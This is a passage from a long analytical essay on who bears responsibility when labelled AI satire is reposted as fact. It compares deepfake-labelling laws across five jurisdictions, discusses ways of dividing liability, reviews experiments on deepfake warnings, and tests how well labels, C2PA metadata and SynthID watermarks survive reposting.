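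The satirist's labelled clip could count as content that must be blocked or as content that only needs a label. She could argue that the strip keeps the clip from deceiving anybody, which would make it lawful as long as the label stays. The cropped copy would then have to be blocked, and the platform would have to tell two almost identical films apart. A cautious platform might block both. Remfry & Sagar's *IT Intermediary Rules Amended* (2026) notes that a platform does not lose its safe harbour by removing synthetic content under the rules, so blocking both is the safer choice.

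WITNESS says the wording of India's rules might be broad enough to cover AI developers, but that in practice the duties fall on platforms that host content. The group had asked India to divide responsibility among developers, deployers and platforms. The government did not adopt this proposal, though it did drop a draft rule that a visible label must cover 10 per cent of the content.

The same amendments cut the time platforms have to remove content after an official order from 36 hours to three. Large platforms must also use automated tools to find and block anything "exactly identical" to content they have already removed under such an order. Akash Karmakar, a technology lawyer in New Delhi, told NPR (2026) that no other country has such an aggressive timeline and that it is open to misuse.

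### Enforcement in India so far

*What is Modi's automated takedown law* (Vengattil and Kalra, 2026) reports that Meta restricted 5.44 million items in India in the first half of 2026, about 130 times as many as in the previous six months. Meta attributes the jump to automated detection of "100% identical copies" rather than to the volume of legal requests.

The youth wing of the Congress party, India's main opposition, disputes that the system catches only copies. In a petition filed at the Delhi High Court on November 25, it said Meta had blocked a birthday greeting, a wedding invitation and other harmless posts whose only common feature was the name or photograph of the party's leader, Rahul Gandhi. Sinha (2026), in *India's Opposition Party Takes Meta's Automated Takedowns to Court*, reports that Meta opposed the petition on December 3 and that the court adjourned the case until January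 18. In a separate case, which the court began considering on November 19, the legal news site LiveLaw (2026) is challenging the rule on automated blocking and wants Meta to restore two Instagram reels about Supreme Court proceedings.

Satirists have also had their work blocked. *Shrinking Digital Space for Humor, Satire, Parody, Sarcasm, and Irony in India*, by the digital rights group SFLC.in, describes a reel in which the comedian Pulkit Mani imitated Prime Minister Narendra Modi greeting foreign leaders. Instagram withheld the reel in India, citing a legal demand, after about 16 million people had viewed it. A student's parody song about unemployment was taken down after a government notice under Section 79. The Delhi High Court restored one parody account, @DrNimoYadav, but left some of its posts blocked.

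These cases are weak evidence about labelling, because SFLC.in mentions none in which a missing AI label was the reason. They are much better evidence of what happens when a government can threaten a platform's safe harbour. In August a parliamentary committee warned Meta that it could lose that protection unless its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, apologised for briefly removing one of Modi's own reels (Hindustan Times, *Meta warned of ‘safe harbour’ protection loss over Modi reel row*, 2026). A company under such pressure has little reason to defend a satirist's clip about a mayor.

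Whether automated blocking also removes the labelled original depends on where the label is. If an official ordered Meta to remove the cropped clip of the mayor, software looking for exact copies would leave the satirist's original up, because the label strip makes the picture different. If she had put the label only in the caption, the software could remove her post too. Kohls would have faced the same problem under California's AB 2655.

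### The mayor's clip under five legal systems

The table shows each actor's obligations if the satirist posts her clip in December 2026 and the stranger posts the cropped copy the same week.

| Law | Developer | Creator | Reposter | Platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | A hidden mark and a way to detect it | A notice that AI made the clip, which may sit beside it if the satire is evident | No labelling duty | No duty to remove a lawful clip; the largest platforms must reduce risks to public debate |
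| England | No marking duty | Nothing, since the labelled clip defames nobody | Nothing, unless the copy seriously harms the mayor's reputation or the reposter meant to cause harm | Nothing, unless the copy is illegal |
| US | A hidden mark in California; no federal duty | No federal duty, and judges have struck down several state ones | Probably nothing | Nothing yet; from January 2027 California requires large platforms to show marks that survive |
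| China | A visible label and a hidden one | A declaration that AI made the clip, even for satire | The same declaration, and no malicious removal of the AI label | A check for marks, and a notice even if AI is only suspected |
| India | A label, a permanent mark and a block on deceptive fakes, if the rules reach developers | A declaration to large platforms that AI made the clip | The same declaration | A check on declarations, a label, and removal within three hours of an order |

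In England, the Online Safety Act 2023 makes it an offence to send a message that the sender knows is false, without a reasonable excuse, intending to cause non-trivial psychological or physical harm to its likely audience. A stranger who only wanted to annoy motorists would probably not be guilty of this offence.

The five systems differ most in how they treat the reposter. Only China forbids cropping out the label, and even there the authorities would have to show malice. India's rules require platforms to stop users from removing labels, but this helps little when a user crops the clip on a phone before uploading it.

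### Who pays when one party cannot

The duties discussed so far concern prevention. If the clip causes a loss that a court can compensate, the court also has to divide the damages among those responsible.

A false report of a car ban probably defames nobody, so suppose instead that the satirist's clip shows the mayor taking a bribe from a bicycle company. The cropped copy ruins his reputation, and a court values his loss at €100,000. Suppose also that a new law makes all four actors liable, and the court assigns 60 per cent of the fault to the stranger, 25 to the platform, 10 to the satirist and 5 to the developer.

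Under several liability, each party pays only its own share. The mayor can't find the stranger, so he collects €40,000 and bears the other €60,000 himself. Under joint liability, he can collect the whole sum from any one of them, and he will choose the platform. The platform can then recover €15,000 from the satirist and the developer, but it still pays €85,000 for a quarter of the fault.

Joint liability can make a defendant pay for far more than its own share of the fault. In *Walt Disney World Co. v. Wood* (1987), a woman was hurt at a Disney attraction when her fiancé rammed her car. The jury put 85 per cent of the fault on him, 14 per cent on her and 1 per cent on Disney, but the Florida Supreme Court upheld a judgment making Disney pay 86 per cent of her damages. Florida has since abolished joint liability for most negligence claims.

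One compromise, in a 1977 model law called the Uniform Comparative Fault Act, is for the court to divide an uncollectable share among the remaining parties in proportion to their fault. In the mayor's case, the platform would pay €62,500, the satirist €25,000 and the developer €12,500. The mayor would get all his money, but the satirist would pay her €25,000 because a stranger cropped out her label.

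Immunity for one party makes joint liability harsher for the others. In the United States, Section 230 would normally shield the platform from liability. The developer might then have to pay the whole €100,000 despite having only 5 per cent of the fault, because it is the only remaining party with money.

The American Restatement (Third) of Torts on apportionment, published in 2000, offers another way to divide damages, which depends on why a party is liable. Under it, someone who negligently fails to protect a victim from another person's deliberate wrong owes the wrongdoer's share as well as their own. An English court put the decorator who left his client's house unlocked in a similar position when it made him pay for what the thief took. If legislators describe the platform's or the satirist's duty as guarding the public against people who strip labels, a court could make that party pay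 the stranger's share too. A fairer law would make only those who knew that the clip was fiction, or ignored a clear warning, liable for the whole loss. The others would pay only their own shares, so the mayor would sometimes recover less than the full loss.

None of these methods helps the people who believed the car ban was real, since they have no claim for damages to divide. For them, the duties to prevent the mistake matter more than any rule about damages.

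### Blaming the next in line

Critics of shared duties say that each actor will blame another. The developer will say the satirist should have made her label bigger, the satirist will blame the stranger, and the platform will say it relied on the stranger's declaration. The law would then not reduce the problem of many hands.

India's experience partly supports the critics. According to SFLC.in, creators whose work disappears often get a notice that mentions a legal demand but not the authority behind it or the reasons for it. The authorities say little, and the platforms say they are obeying the law. Hindustan Times' *In spotlight after HC ruling* (2026) reports that a High Court has held that natural justice requires notifying affected users, though the rules don't.

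Defenders of divided responsibility reply that people can easily shift blame only when a duty is vague or several people share it. If the developer must mark the file, the creator must label it, the reposter must not crop out the label and the platform must check for it, an investigator can ask each of them whether they did so. Thompson's approach works the same way. China's measures also make a file easier to trace, since developers and platforms must both add their codes and reference numbers to its metadata. An investigator with several copies might work out where the label disappeared, although a screen recording like the stranger's would lose the metadata.

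The trail also creates risks, particularly for satirists who mock powerful people. WITNESS notes that India's identifiers show which service handled a clip but not what AI did to it, and that nothing stops a government from making platforms link them to individual accounts. The Indian rules also let a platform reveal a user's identity to a complainant who claims to be a victim, where the law allows, and WITNESS objects that the user gets no warning. An offended mayor could use such a rule to identify the satirist who made a clip instead of the person who reposted it as fact.

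### The burden on small creators

A large developer can employ lawyers to read five sets of rules, but a satirist who posts on several platforms has to follow them herself. She may need one notice for European viewers, a declaration on each platform, and a clean file that she has to request under Chinese law. She may also give up on a joke because she can't tell which rule it breaks. Scroll.in reports that the Editors Guild of India, citing the Internet Freedom Foundation, warned of a "prior restraint" on satirical and parodic AI content.

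Legislators can reduce the paperwork by requiring less of amateurs and smaller companies. The EU exempts amateurs and caps fines lower for small businesses, and India requires only large platforms to check declarations. Companies could also store one standard declaration in the file for every platform to read, so the satirist wouldn't have to repeat it.

But such relief helps only before publication. After a removal, the creator has to find out who ordered it and then pay for a court case, and SFLC.in notes that students, cartoonists and anonymous users may lack the time or money. A system of shared responsibility needs quick notice and a cheap appeal as much as it needs labels, but India's rules provide neither for synthetic content, and China's measures contain no appeal. NPR reports that India's ministry has since proposed rules that would restrict creators directly, adding to their burden.

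### Whom people hold responsible

Surveys find public support for sharing responsibility, but the answers depend on the question. In December 2016 the Pew Research Center asked 1,002 American adults how much responsibility various groups had for stopping fake news. Forty-five per cent assigned a great deal to the government and politicians, 43 per cent to the public, and 42 per cent to social networks and search engines. Only 15 per cent assigned a great deal to all three.

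In 2019 Pew asked people to pick the group with the most responsibility for reducing made-up news. Fifty-three per cent chose the news media, 20 per cent the public, 12 per cent the government and 9 per cent technology companies. The news media were not part of the chain that led from the satirist to the two million viewings. Both surveys predate today's AI tools and covered falsehoods in general, so they are a poor guide to what people would think of a cropped parody.

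In *Signals of Provenance*, Ide, Park and colleagues (2025) interviewed 28 people, 13 of them blind or with low vision, and watched them look through AI-made videos, images and audio on YouTube, TikTok and Instagram. When asked how to improve the notices on such content, participants gave views on how creators and platforms should divide the work, and on the timing and placement of notices. They often overlooked the labels that platforms had added and relied more on titles, descriptions and comments, which were easier to see and more familiar. Those cues are lost when someone copies only the video.

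## Do viewers believe fiction that is labelled?

The people Ide and colleagues interviewed often overlooked the labels that platforms had added. This is a problem for the case against the reposter, which assumes that people who watch labelled fiction know it is fiction. If nearly everybody who saw Kohls's titled post knew it was a parody, only the copies misled people, and whoever made the copies is at fault. But if many people believed the titled post too, the reposter added to an existing mistake, and the creator and the platform share the fault.

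To choose between these accounts, we need to know what share of viewers believe the labelled original and what share believe a copy without the label. If 5 viewers in 100 believe the original and 60 in 100 believe the copy, removing the label explains 55 of the 60 mistakes about the copy. If 50 in 100 believe the original, it explains only 10.

### Mark Carney's car rules

On April 27, 2025, the day before a Canadian federal election, a video of Prime Minister Mark Carney began to spread on TikTok. He seemed to announce that the government would soon phase out older cars for "safety and emission standards" and introduce other transport rules. Canada already planned for all new cars to be zero-emission by 2035, so the announcement sounded like an existing policy brought forward. The maker had altered real footage of a speech Carney gave in March about American tariffs to change what he said.

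According to *Deepfake video of Canadian Prime Minister reaches millions on TikTok, X*, a 2025 case study by the disinformation research group DFRLab, the first post had three signs of AI. TikTok's "Creator labeled as AI-generated" tag appeared under the caption, the caption named the voice-cloning tool Fish Audio, and that name also appeared as a watermark on the picture. These showed that AI had made the audio, but not that the announcement was invented. The account, @smart.feed, had posted other AI videos, including obvious parodies in which Carney and Ontario premier Doug Ford made exaggerated claims.

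The post had over two million views, 37,000 likes and 83,000 shares before it disappeared from TikTok. Radio-Canada counted more than three million views in one day. Some commenters did not suspect the post was fake, and many of the worried comments came from Americans, who had less reason to know Canada's car policy.

Copies reached X a few days after the election. DFRLab found eighteen posts there, and the two most viewed, both from May 4, had about 2.4 million and 1.5 million views. Volunteers attached community notes linking to the real speech to many of the copies. X added its own "manipulated media" label to the most viewed post but not to the second.

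The claim then spread without the film. On May 5 a TikTok commentator called Grace Unfiltered told his almost 200,000 followers about the new Canadian rules as if the rules were real, without showing the footage. His video had almost four million views and over 50,000 shares. Another commentator, Real White Rabbit, did the same and had about 2.7 million views. Together, the two videos drew roughly as many views as the labelled original and the two big copies on X combined.

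No label or mark could have reached the commentators' viewers, because there was no clip to attach it to. The commentators made the claim in their own words, so they clearly asserted it, whatever sharing a clip means. But they may have believed it, and if so, Hart and Honoré's principle would excuse them as it excuses other honest sharers. The comments show that the labelled post fooled some people, but we can't tell from them whether it fooled one viewer in fifty or one in two.

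### A notice at the end of the caption

The labels on the Carney post were visible but did not reveal that the speech was fiction. A post about a protest in Gosport, on the south coast of England, had a clearer notice, but it came late in the caption. On November 8, 2026, a Facebook account called UK Today posted a video of a crowd chanting "Deport". The fact-checking site Lead Stories reproduced the caption, which began with the headline "HUNDREDS GATHER FOR MIGRATION PROTEST IN GOSPORT", followed by two paragraphs and a question to readers. The notice came after these, and said that AI had made the reel for "creative and illustrative purposes" and that it did not show a verified protest.

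That notice is clearer than anything on the Carney post. However, Facebook usually shows only the first lines of a long caption until the reader expands it, so many people would have seen the headline but not the notice. Anyone looking closely could have told that the film was not real footage, because a shop sign read "Teso" instead of "Tesco" and a phone vanished from a man's hand.

Real protests had also taken place in Gosport, on October 25. Viewers who believed the reel were wrong about the footage but roughly right that people there had marched against immigration. Those who believed the Carney video were wrong about the law. The headline imitated news so closely that the notice may have been an excuse, like those used by accounts that sell invented news. But even a notice posted sincerely would have reached few of the people who needed it.

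Nineteen days later, Full Fact's *AI-generated protest video shared thousands of times online* (2026) covered a similar film of a British crowd carrying flags. One man in it says, "The mainstream media refuses to show you this". Viewers who hear this have a reason to dismiss the lack of newspaper coverage, although looking for such coverage is one of the few checks an ordinary person can make.

### What fact-checks leave out

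Fact-checkers write about fiction that is spreading as fact or seems likely to. Suppose a satirist posts 1,000 labelled clips and three of them fool enough people to attract a fact-checker. The label failed in all three cases in the fact-checker's archive, so somebody who read only the archive would conclude that labels never work, although the other 997 clips caused no recorded trouble.

The Gosport article is even weaker evidence, because Lead Stories gave no view count and quoted nobody who believed the reel. Cases like these can prove that a labelled clip is able to mislead, and often show how, but they can't provide either of the two figures the positions depend on.

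The Carney case allows one rough comparison. The same account made other AI videos of politicians with similar tools, and DFRLab thought some of them were obviously jokes. The news agency AFP had debunked one of the account's earlier videos, but the car announcement was the one that spread worldwide. The most likely reason is its script, which imitated a government announcement and contained nothing absurd. If so, viewers recognise satire mainly from its content, and a label matters most when the joke is hard to see.

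### Satire taken for news before AI video

The best-known surveys of misread satire cover written stories and date from 2019, before convincing AI video was common. The communication researchers Kelly Garrett, Robert Bond and Shannon Poulsen describe them in Ohio State News' *Too many people think satirical news is real*. Every two weeks for six months, they picked ten of the most widely shared false political stories, some of them satire and some meant to deceive. They turned the stories into claims, 120 in all, and asked a representative group of more than 800 Americans whether each was true and how sure they were.

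Twenty-three of these falsehoods came from The Babylon Bee. At least 15 per cent of Republicans rated eight of them "definitely true", including one based on invented quotations attributed to the congresswoman Ilhan Omar. Nine came from The Onion, and Democrats were more often fooled by those. Almost one in eight Democrats was certain that Kellyanne Conway, an adviser to President Trump, had questioned the value of the rule of law.

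The researchers asked respondents about claims without showing them the article, the site's name or its slogan. The surveys therefore come closer to measuring belief in satire that has lost its context, though people often cite them as proof that readers can't recognise satire. Some respondents had perhaps never come across the story and guessed that it was the sort of thing Omar would say. The numbers are also lower than the publicity suggests, since for the other fifteen Babylon Bee stories fewer than 15 per cent of Republicans were certain that the story was true. However, these figures leave out everyone who thought a story was probably true.

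In two studies, Garrett and Poulsen showed people inaccurate Facebook posts with different flags, including a warning that fact-checkers had disputed the post and a notice that it came from a humour site. Ohio State University's *Garrett and Poulsen Publish "Flagging Facebook Falsehoods"* (2019) reports that people were more likely to see a post as false when the flag identified it as humour. The humour flag also made people less willing to share the post, and they valued the warning.

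The finding makes sense if people want to know why a false story exists. A fact-checker's flag contradicts the story without explaining why it exists, and a partisan can suppose that the fact-checker is biased. The label "This site publishes jokes" explains the story without accusing the reader's side of lying. A platform that restored a satirist's own label to a copy would use almost the same wording.

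### Warned viewers and deepfake video

Video may be harder to discount than a headline. The psychologists Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested this in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, using films they made themselves so nobody could have seen them before. In one, an invented council official, John Carter, admits in a bar that he took a bribe. In the other, an invented vegan influencer, Amelia Palmer, confesses to eating a burger. Each film had a real version with an actor and a deepfake version with the same script.

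Before the film, some participants read a specific warning that it had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake video". Others read a general warning that deepfakes exist, and the rest read no warning. After watching, all participants rated whether the person was guilty and explained why. The table shows the share of each group who thought the person was guilty and gave the film as a reason.

| Film | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
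|---|---|---|---|
| Bribe, deepfake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Bribe, real | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| Burger, deepfake | 87.5% | not tested | 56.0% |
| Burger, real | 83.3% | not tested | 78.9% |

Another group watched the bribe film with noise covering the incriminating words, and only 10.4 per cent of them thought Carter was guilty because of the film.

The two deepfake rows give the closest comparison between a labelled original and an unlabelled copy. If people like these participants saw a repost of the deepfake with the warning cut off, the warning would have prevented about 46 per cent of their mistakes about the bribe and 36 per cent of those about the burger.

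In each of three experiments, roughly half of the participants who had been warned and said the video was fake still cited it as a reason for thinking the person guilty. People who believed a video was fake also tended to cite visual flaws as their reason, and fewer mentioned the warning. Labels may therefore become less effective as AI tools improve and the flaws disappear.

These percentages are rough because the groups had only 34 to 60 members. The true figure behind the 47.1 per cent could be anywhere from about 30 to 65 per cent. The researchers also admit a deeper problem, that Carter never existed. Participants had to decide what was true inside a story, and some may have treated the confession as part of its plot, as filmgoers do when they conclude that a character is a thief. Outside a laboratory, a viewer can check whether any newspaper has reported the bribe.

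*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) describes two larger experiments, each with 1,250 British participants. Everyone read a briefing about an invented hit-and-run accident. Most then watched a deepfake podcast clip in which a witness named a local politician as the driver. A warning that the clip was a deepfake, and so probably false, reduced belief in his guilt, but warned viewers still blamed him more than people who had read only the briefing. In the second experiment, some viewers heard an introduction that mentioned the witness's fraud convictions. When these viewers were also warned, the clip still had about half the effect it had when the witness was a respected doctor and viewers were not warned.

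Their explanation is that people dislike incomplete accounts. The briefing named no other driver, so viewers who rejected the accusation had nobody left to blame. Political parody seldom leaves such a gap. Viewers of the Harris parody didn't need to know who had called her a diversity hire, and most already knew something about how she talks. Spearing and colleagues suggest that warnings may work better when a fake contradicts what people know of a famous person. A labelled parody of a candidate should therefore mislead a smaller share of viewers than the bribe film did, while a labelled forgery of a plausible policy, like the Carney one, should mislead a share closer to the bribe film's.

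All these warnings were also stronger than the labels on real platforms. Spearing and colleagues showed theirs alone on screen for at least five seconds before the clip began, and they note that people may not notice subtler labels elsewhere. Laboratory experiments therefore overstate how well labels work in one respect and how much belief persists despite them in another, and nobody knows which error is larger.

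### Influence without belief

Some studies that find labels fail measure something other than mistaken belief. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes research in the United States and the Netherlands in which viewers watched deepfakes of politicians. Fact-checks made people less likely to believe the footage but did not repair the politicians' reputations. Most of the ill feeling had faded by the end of the week.

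That result is less relevant than it seems to the question of who misled the public, because people who think worse of a politician after a joke they understood have not mistaken anything for fact. Jerry Falwell sued *Hustler* over a parody of this kind, and the Supreme Court ruled against him. The result is more troubling when the fiction invents an event, because someone who knows a bribe never happened has no good reason to think worse of the official for it.

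*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments about public policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. Some were told that an AI had written the message, some that a human expert had, and some were told nothing. Of those who saw a label, 94.6 per cent believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how far the messages changed people's minds. This doesn't show that labels would also fail on fake film, because an argument for paying athletes is as good or bad whoever wrote it, whereas film of a speech is worthless as evidence if nobody gave the speech.

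### "AI-generated" and "satire"

Lawmakers have mostly chosen "AI" for their labels and satirists mostly choose "parody", so it is important to know whether the wording matters. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) compared labels about how an image was made with labels about the harm it might do. The American participants saw only misleading AI images. "AI-generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, a small effect, and "Manipulated" lowered it by 0.27. According to *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a later paper on crediting AI work in social media feeds, labels that only gave the AI origin did little to change whether people meant to engage with a post, which matters here because engagement produces the copies.

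Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan made a similar comparison in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, with 877 German Instagram users in April 2025. Each person saw twelve posts, half of them real photographs and half AI images, such as one of the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring. They rated from 0 to 1 whether the event had taken place. The labels "AI-generated" and "Misleading" each lowered the rating by about 0.09. The researchers think people treat any label as a general signal to be careful and pay little attention to its wording. But the test couldn't show much difference between the labels, because the small print under both mentioned AI.

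Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, asked 1,354 people in the United States and the EU to judge news posts. Each post paired a true or false claim with a real photograph or an AI image. When a false claim had an AI image, labelling the image as AI-generated raised the share of correct answers from 82.1 to 84.9 per cent. However, people who saw labels also disbelieved more true claims that came with AI images, because they took "AI-generated" to mean "false".

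That shortcut would be right about the Harris parody but wrong about the AI-made Schumer advertisement. The gain of under three points also looks smaller than it is, because most people already doubted the false claims, so there were few mistaken beliefs for the label to correct.

The size of a label seems to matter more than its wording. In *Human or AI?*, Lockhart and Tessono (2025) showed 2,472 Canadian residents an imitation Facebook feed. Small AI labels had no meaningful effect on trust or sharing. A screen that covered the post until the user dismissed it significantly reduced exposure, but no social media company used one. The German participants did respond to an ordinary-sized label, perhaps because they had to judge every image as they saw it, unlike people scrolling through a feed.

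Lockhart and Tessono also summarise a 2024 study by Lu and Yuan, the one that comes closest to labelled parody. Lu and Yuan showed 2,808 Americans deepfakes of politicians who voiced opposing views on climate change, with or without an AI disclaimer. Viewers who saw the disclaimer were better at recognising the clips as deepfake parodies.

No published study appears to have measured belief in both a labelled satirical video and its unlabelled copies, or to have compared the labels "satire" and "AI-generated" on the same clip. The experiment would not be expensive. Researchers could show strangers the same parody with a title, a word on the screen, the EU's icon or no label, and ask whether the politician had really spoken. They could also ask whether it was funny, to test whether labels spoil the joke. Judge Mendez did not have that evidence.

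### Clips that have no label

When some clips in a feed have labels, viewers may assume that the rest are real. In the German experiment, people who had seen labels rated unlabelled images as slightly more authentic, by about 0.02 on the same scale, or a fifth of the label's direct effect. The increase was clearest for real photographs, where it is harmless. For unlabelled AI images, it was about half as large and could have been due to chance.

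*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments with 11,044 people in which labelling only some content made the unlabelled content seem more authentic. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that people who saw labels believed more of the false claims that came with real photographs. In other research, warnings made people distrust everything. Spearing and colleagues cite both kinds of result without choosing between them.

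If the effect is real, it is small for any one clip, but it applies to every clip that has lost its label. Satirists who label their work, and laws that require them to, would then make unlabelled copies of that work a little more convincing.

### How the evidence affects each view

The reposter is still the easiest person to blame, but for less of the damage than the simple argument implies. By Clark and Lewandowsky's figures, someone who removes an unmissable warning from a serious deepfake causes a little under half of the mistakes among people who see that copy. The share should be higher for an obvious parody with a clear title, because fewer people would have believed the original. It should be close to nothing if the label was a small tag that viewers ignored. A reposter with a large following also reaches viewers the original never would have. Kohls's title was clear, so the evidence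 leans towards blaming Musk more than Kohls for the Harris video, but it doesn't show how much more.

The experiments somewhat weaken the case for making creators label their work. An earlier example assumed that an on-screen notice, which takes ten minutes to add, would protect most of the people a satirist's clip would otherwise mislead. In the experiments, even a full-screen warning protected fewer than half, and European rules let satirists place notices beside the picture, where they are much easier to miss. Garrett and Poulsen's results suggest that a satirist should write "satire" where people will see it, and the law should not let an AI icon replace that word. The experiments also weaken the satirists' objection that a notice spoils the joke, because a notice can't do much harm if most viewers overlook it.

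These findings give the least support to developers' marks, since a label openly stating that an image was made with AI moved belief by only a few points. A mark would help more with a clip like the Carney one, where nothing in the script reveals that it is fiction and the viewer has some reason to check. But the Carney post displayed its AI origin in three places and still spread as news.

Platforms bear more of the responsibility. They decide how large a label is and whether it covers the clip, and size made the difference in Canada. Only they can limit how far a clip spreads when viewers disregard its label. A platform that restored the satirist's own description to a copy would be using the kind of label that worked best in 2019. These measures would not have stopped the commentators who repeated Carney's supposed rules. A platform could have caught them only by checking what people say,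 which is much closer to censorship than matching copies of a film.

The experiments help anyone who would divide responsibility to choose between the columns of the earlier table on the mayor's car ban. A warning that nobody can miss prevents about half the harm, as the first column assumed for the creator's label. A small tag, like most labels now in use, belongs in the column where viewers ignore labels, and there the creator's ten euros barely pay for themselves.

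## Do labels and marks survive reposting?

In the experiments on belief, everyone in the labelled groups was shown a label, but people who come across a reposted clip often see none. Requiring creators or developers to attach a label or mark therefore prevents mistakes only if the label or mark is still in the copy and a viewer or platform can read it.

Whether labels and marks survive reposting matters more to some views of responsibility than to others. Someone who crops out a label is to blame whether or not any other mark survives. The case for creators' labels is much stronger if the labels survive ordinary copying, and the case for developers' marks depends almost entirely on the marks surviving it. Platforms also need the marks, because without them they have to guess which uploads are AI-made.

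### Labels that viewers can see

A downloaded file doesn't include the caption or the platform's AI tag, because the platform stores these in its own records. The app only displays them near the picture, for instance under the username on TikTok or in the description on YouTube, as Ide and colleagues describe.

Platforms could write an AI label into the files that users download. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do. In September 2026, the researchers posted AI-made files on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, then downloaded them again where they could. Only TikTok consistently put its own AI label into the downloaded file. The European Commission's guidelines on elections recommend that platforms keep such labels when people re-share content.

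Text inside the picture survives reposting better, but people can remove it without meaning to. Cropping a wide film to fit a phone can cut off the sides, where makers often put notices, and shortening a film can remove the seconds in which the notice appears. A small sign may also tell viewers little. Among 141 AI-made or 3D-rendered posts that Rijsbosch and colleagues examined, 31 had a visible sign of AI in the picture. In 14 of those, the only sign was a small Gemini symbol in the bottom right corner, which helps only people who recognise it as the logo of Google's AI.

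### Signed metadata

In C2PA, the open standard for signed metadata, the record is called a manifest. It contains a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the content. A checking program computes the hash again and compares the two. OpenAI's *Content provenance*, a guide for software developers, lists the possible results as "trusted", "valid", "invalid" and "not present".

Most reposted clips have no manifest to check. Platforms normally re-encode an uploaded video to suit different phones and connections, and the software drops the manifest unless engineers program it to keep it. Copying the old manifest across would not be enough because the new file does not match the stored hash, so the platform would have to sign a new manifest that refers to the old one.

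The metadata can also disappear before anyone uploads the file. The Decoder, a technology news site, found that a video from OpenAI's generator Sora kept its credentials when saved with Sora's download button but lost them when saved through the browser's menu. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, lost the metadata by saving an AI video to a laptop before uploading it elsewhere. An ordinary reposter could remove the metadata in the same ways without knowing it existed.

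### Invisible watermarks

Google's SynthID instead puts its signal in the pixels. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) explains how Google DeepMind built the version for images. One neural network, the encoder, adds a faint pattern to a finished picture. Another, the decoder, scores how likely any picture is to contain the pattern, and the software reports a watermark if the score is above a set threshold. Google trained both networks on altered pictures so that the decoder would still find the pattern after common edits. The pattern can also hold a short message, the payload, which the decoder reads separately.

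The designers had to balance durability, invisibility and message length. A stronger pattern survives more editing but is easier to see, and a longer message is harder to recover. StegaStamp, an older watermark, withstood noise and compression very well, but it damaged pictures most visibly in Google's tests with human raters.

Gowal and colleagues tested a version of Google's image watermark that the company offers to other companies. They used 10,000 photographs and 30 kinds of edit, including crops, filters, compression and added text, and set the decoder's threshold so that it would wrongly flag one unmarked picture in 1,000. The decoder found 99.98 per cent of the watermarks after edits of random strength. On the hardest test, which combined several edits at full strength, it found 98.06 per cent. Seven rival methods found between 66 and 91 per cent after the random edits, and none found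 more than 56 per cent on the hardest test.

The payload was more fragile. After the hardest combinations, the decoder read only about 89 per cent of its bits correctly, so a message without built-in repetition could be unreadable. A badly degraded copy may therefore still show that the picture has a watermark, but not which model made it.

Google ran these tests on its own product, with still pictures and simulated edits. There is less evidence from real platforms, but it mostly supports Google's results. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their files again, most of the original signals were gone, but OpenAI's and Google's verification tools could still detect their own. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) describes a check of images from X, which had lost all their C2PA metadata. OpenAI's tool found SynthID in 36 of 200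 images made with OpenAI's image generator, and in none of the images made without AI.

The main reason for the low result of 36 out of 200 is that most of the AI images in the sample had no watermark to find, because OpenAI only began adding SynthID to images in May 2026. The same problem affects the whole system, since the Harris and Gaza films came out long before then. OpenAI added SynthID to audio on July 31, 2026, according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). If a satirist cloned a voice with OpenAI's tools today, the finished film's audio might therefore still contain a watermark.

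Current AI generators also mark their files inconsistently. Rijsbosch and colleagues inspected files from ten popular generators and found that six added C2PA metadata that a public tool could verify. Three, from Google, OpenAI and Runway, added a SynthID watermark that the researchers could detect. Luma's files had only a visible logo. Some of the others may use private watermarks that outsiders can't check.

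Google's Gemini recognises only SynthID marks from Google's own tools, and OpenAI's Verify page recognises only marks from OpenAI's tools. According to EBU Spotlight, a verification service for broadcasters, OpenAI's page accepts still images and audio but not video files. Determined people can remove or forge watermarks. Gowal and colleagues write that perfect security is impossible and that they aimed to make attacks difficult and expensive.

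### False alarms

A false alarm, in which the software reports a mark on a genuine recording, can do as much harm as a missed fake. A platform that labelled a real film of a politician "AI-generated" would give him an excuse to deny it.

Published false-alarm rates can be too low. *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing* (2026) examined seven research watermarks with detection thresholds meant to give 1 per cent false alarms. The testers had set each threshold using only 100 unmarked images, so it depended on the one or two highest scores. On 500 fresh images, five of the methods wrongly flagged between 1.7 and 3.4 per cent, and the other two about 1 per cent.

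Small differences in error rates matter when software scans a whole feed. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) gives the formula for the share of flags that are right. Suppose 100 clips in 10,000 are AI-made, and a detector catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It flags 90 AI clips and 99 real ones, so only about 48 per cent of its flags are right. If every AI clip carried a SynthID watermark and the detector matched Google's laboratory figures, it would flag about 100 AI clips and 10 real ones, so 91 per cent would be right. At a false-alarm rate of 3.4 per cent, fewer than one flag in four would be right even if the detector missed nothing.

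The detector's flags are much more reliable for a fact-checker, who looks only at clips that already seem suspicious. If half the clips she tests are AI-made, about 99 per cent of the flags are right, compared with 48 per cent in the feed. A court hearing a dispute about one clip is closer to her position than to the platform's.

If a clip has no mark, the only automatic test left is a classifier, software that looks for the typical flaws of AI pictures. Companies such as Hive and Sightengine sell access to them. *VendorBench-100* (2026), a comparison of detection services, notes that the industry publishes little about how its products work. To weigh a score of "92.7% likely", a judge would need to know how often the service gives that score to genuine films, because the score is not a measured error rate.

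### What platforms labelled

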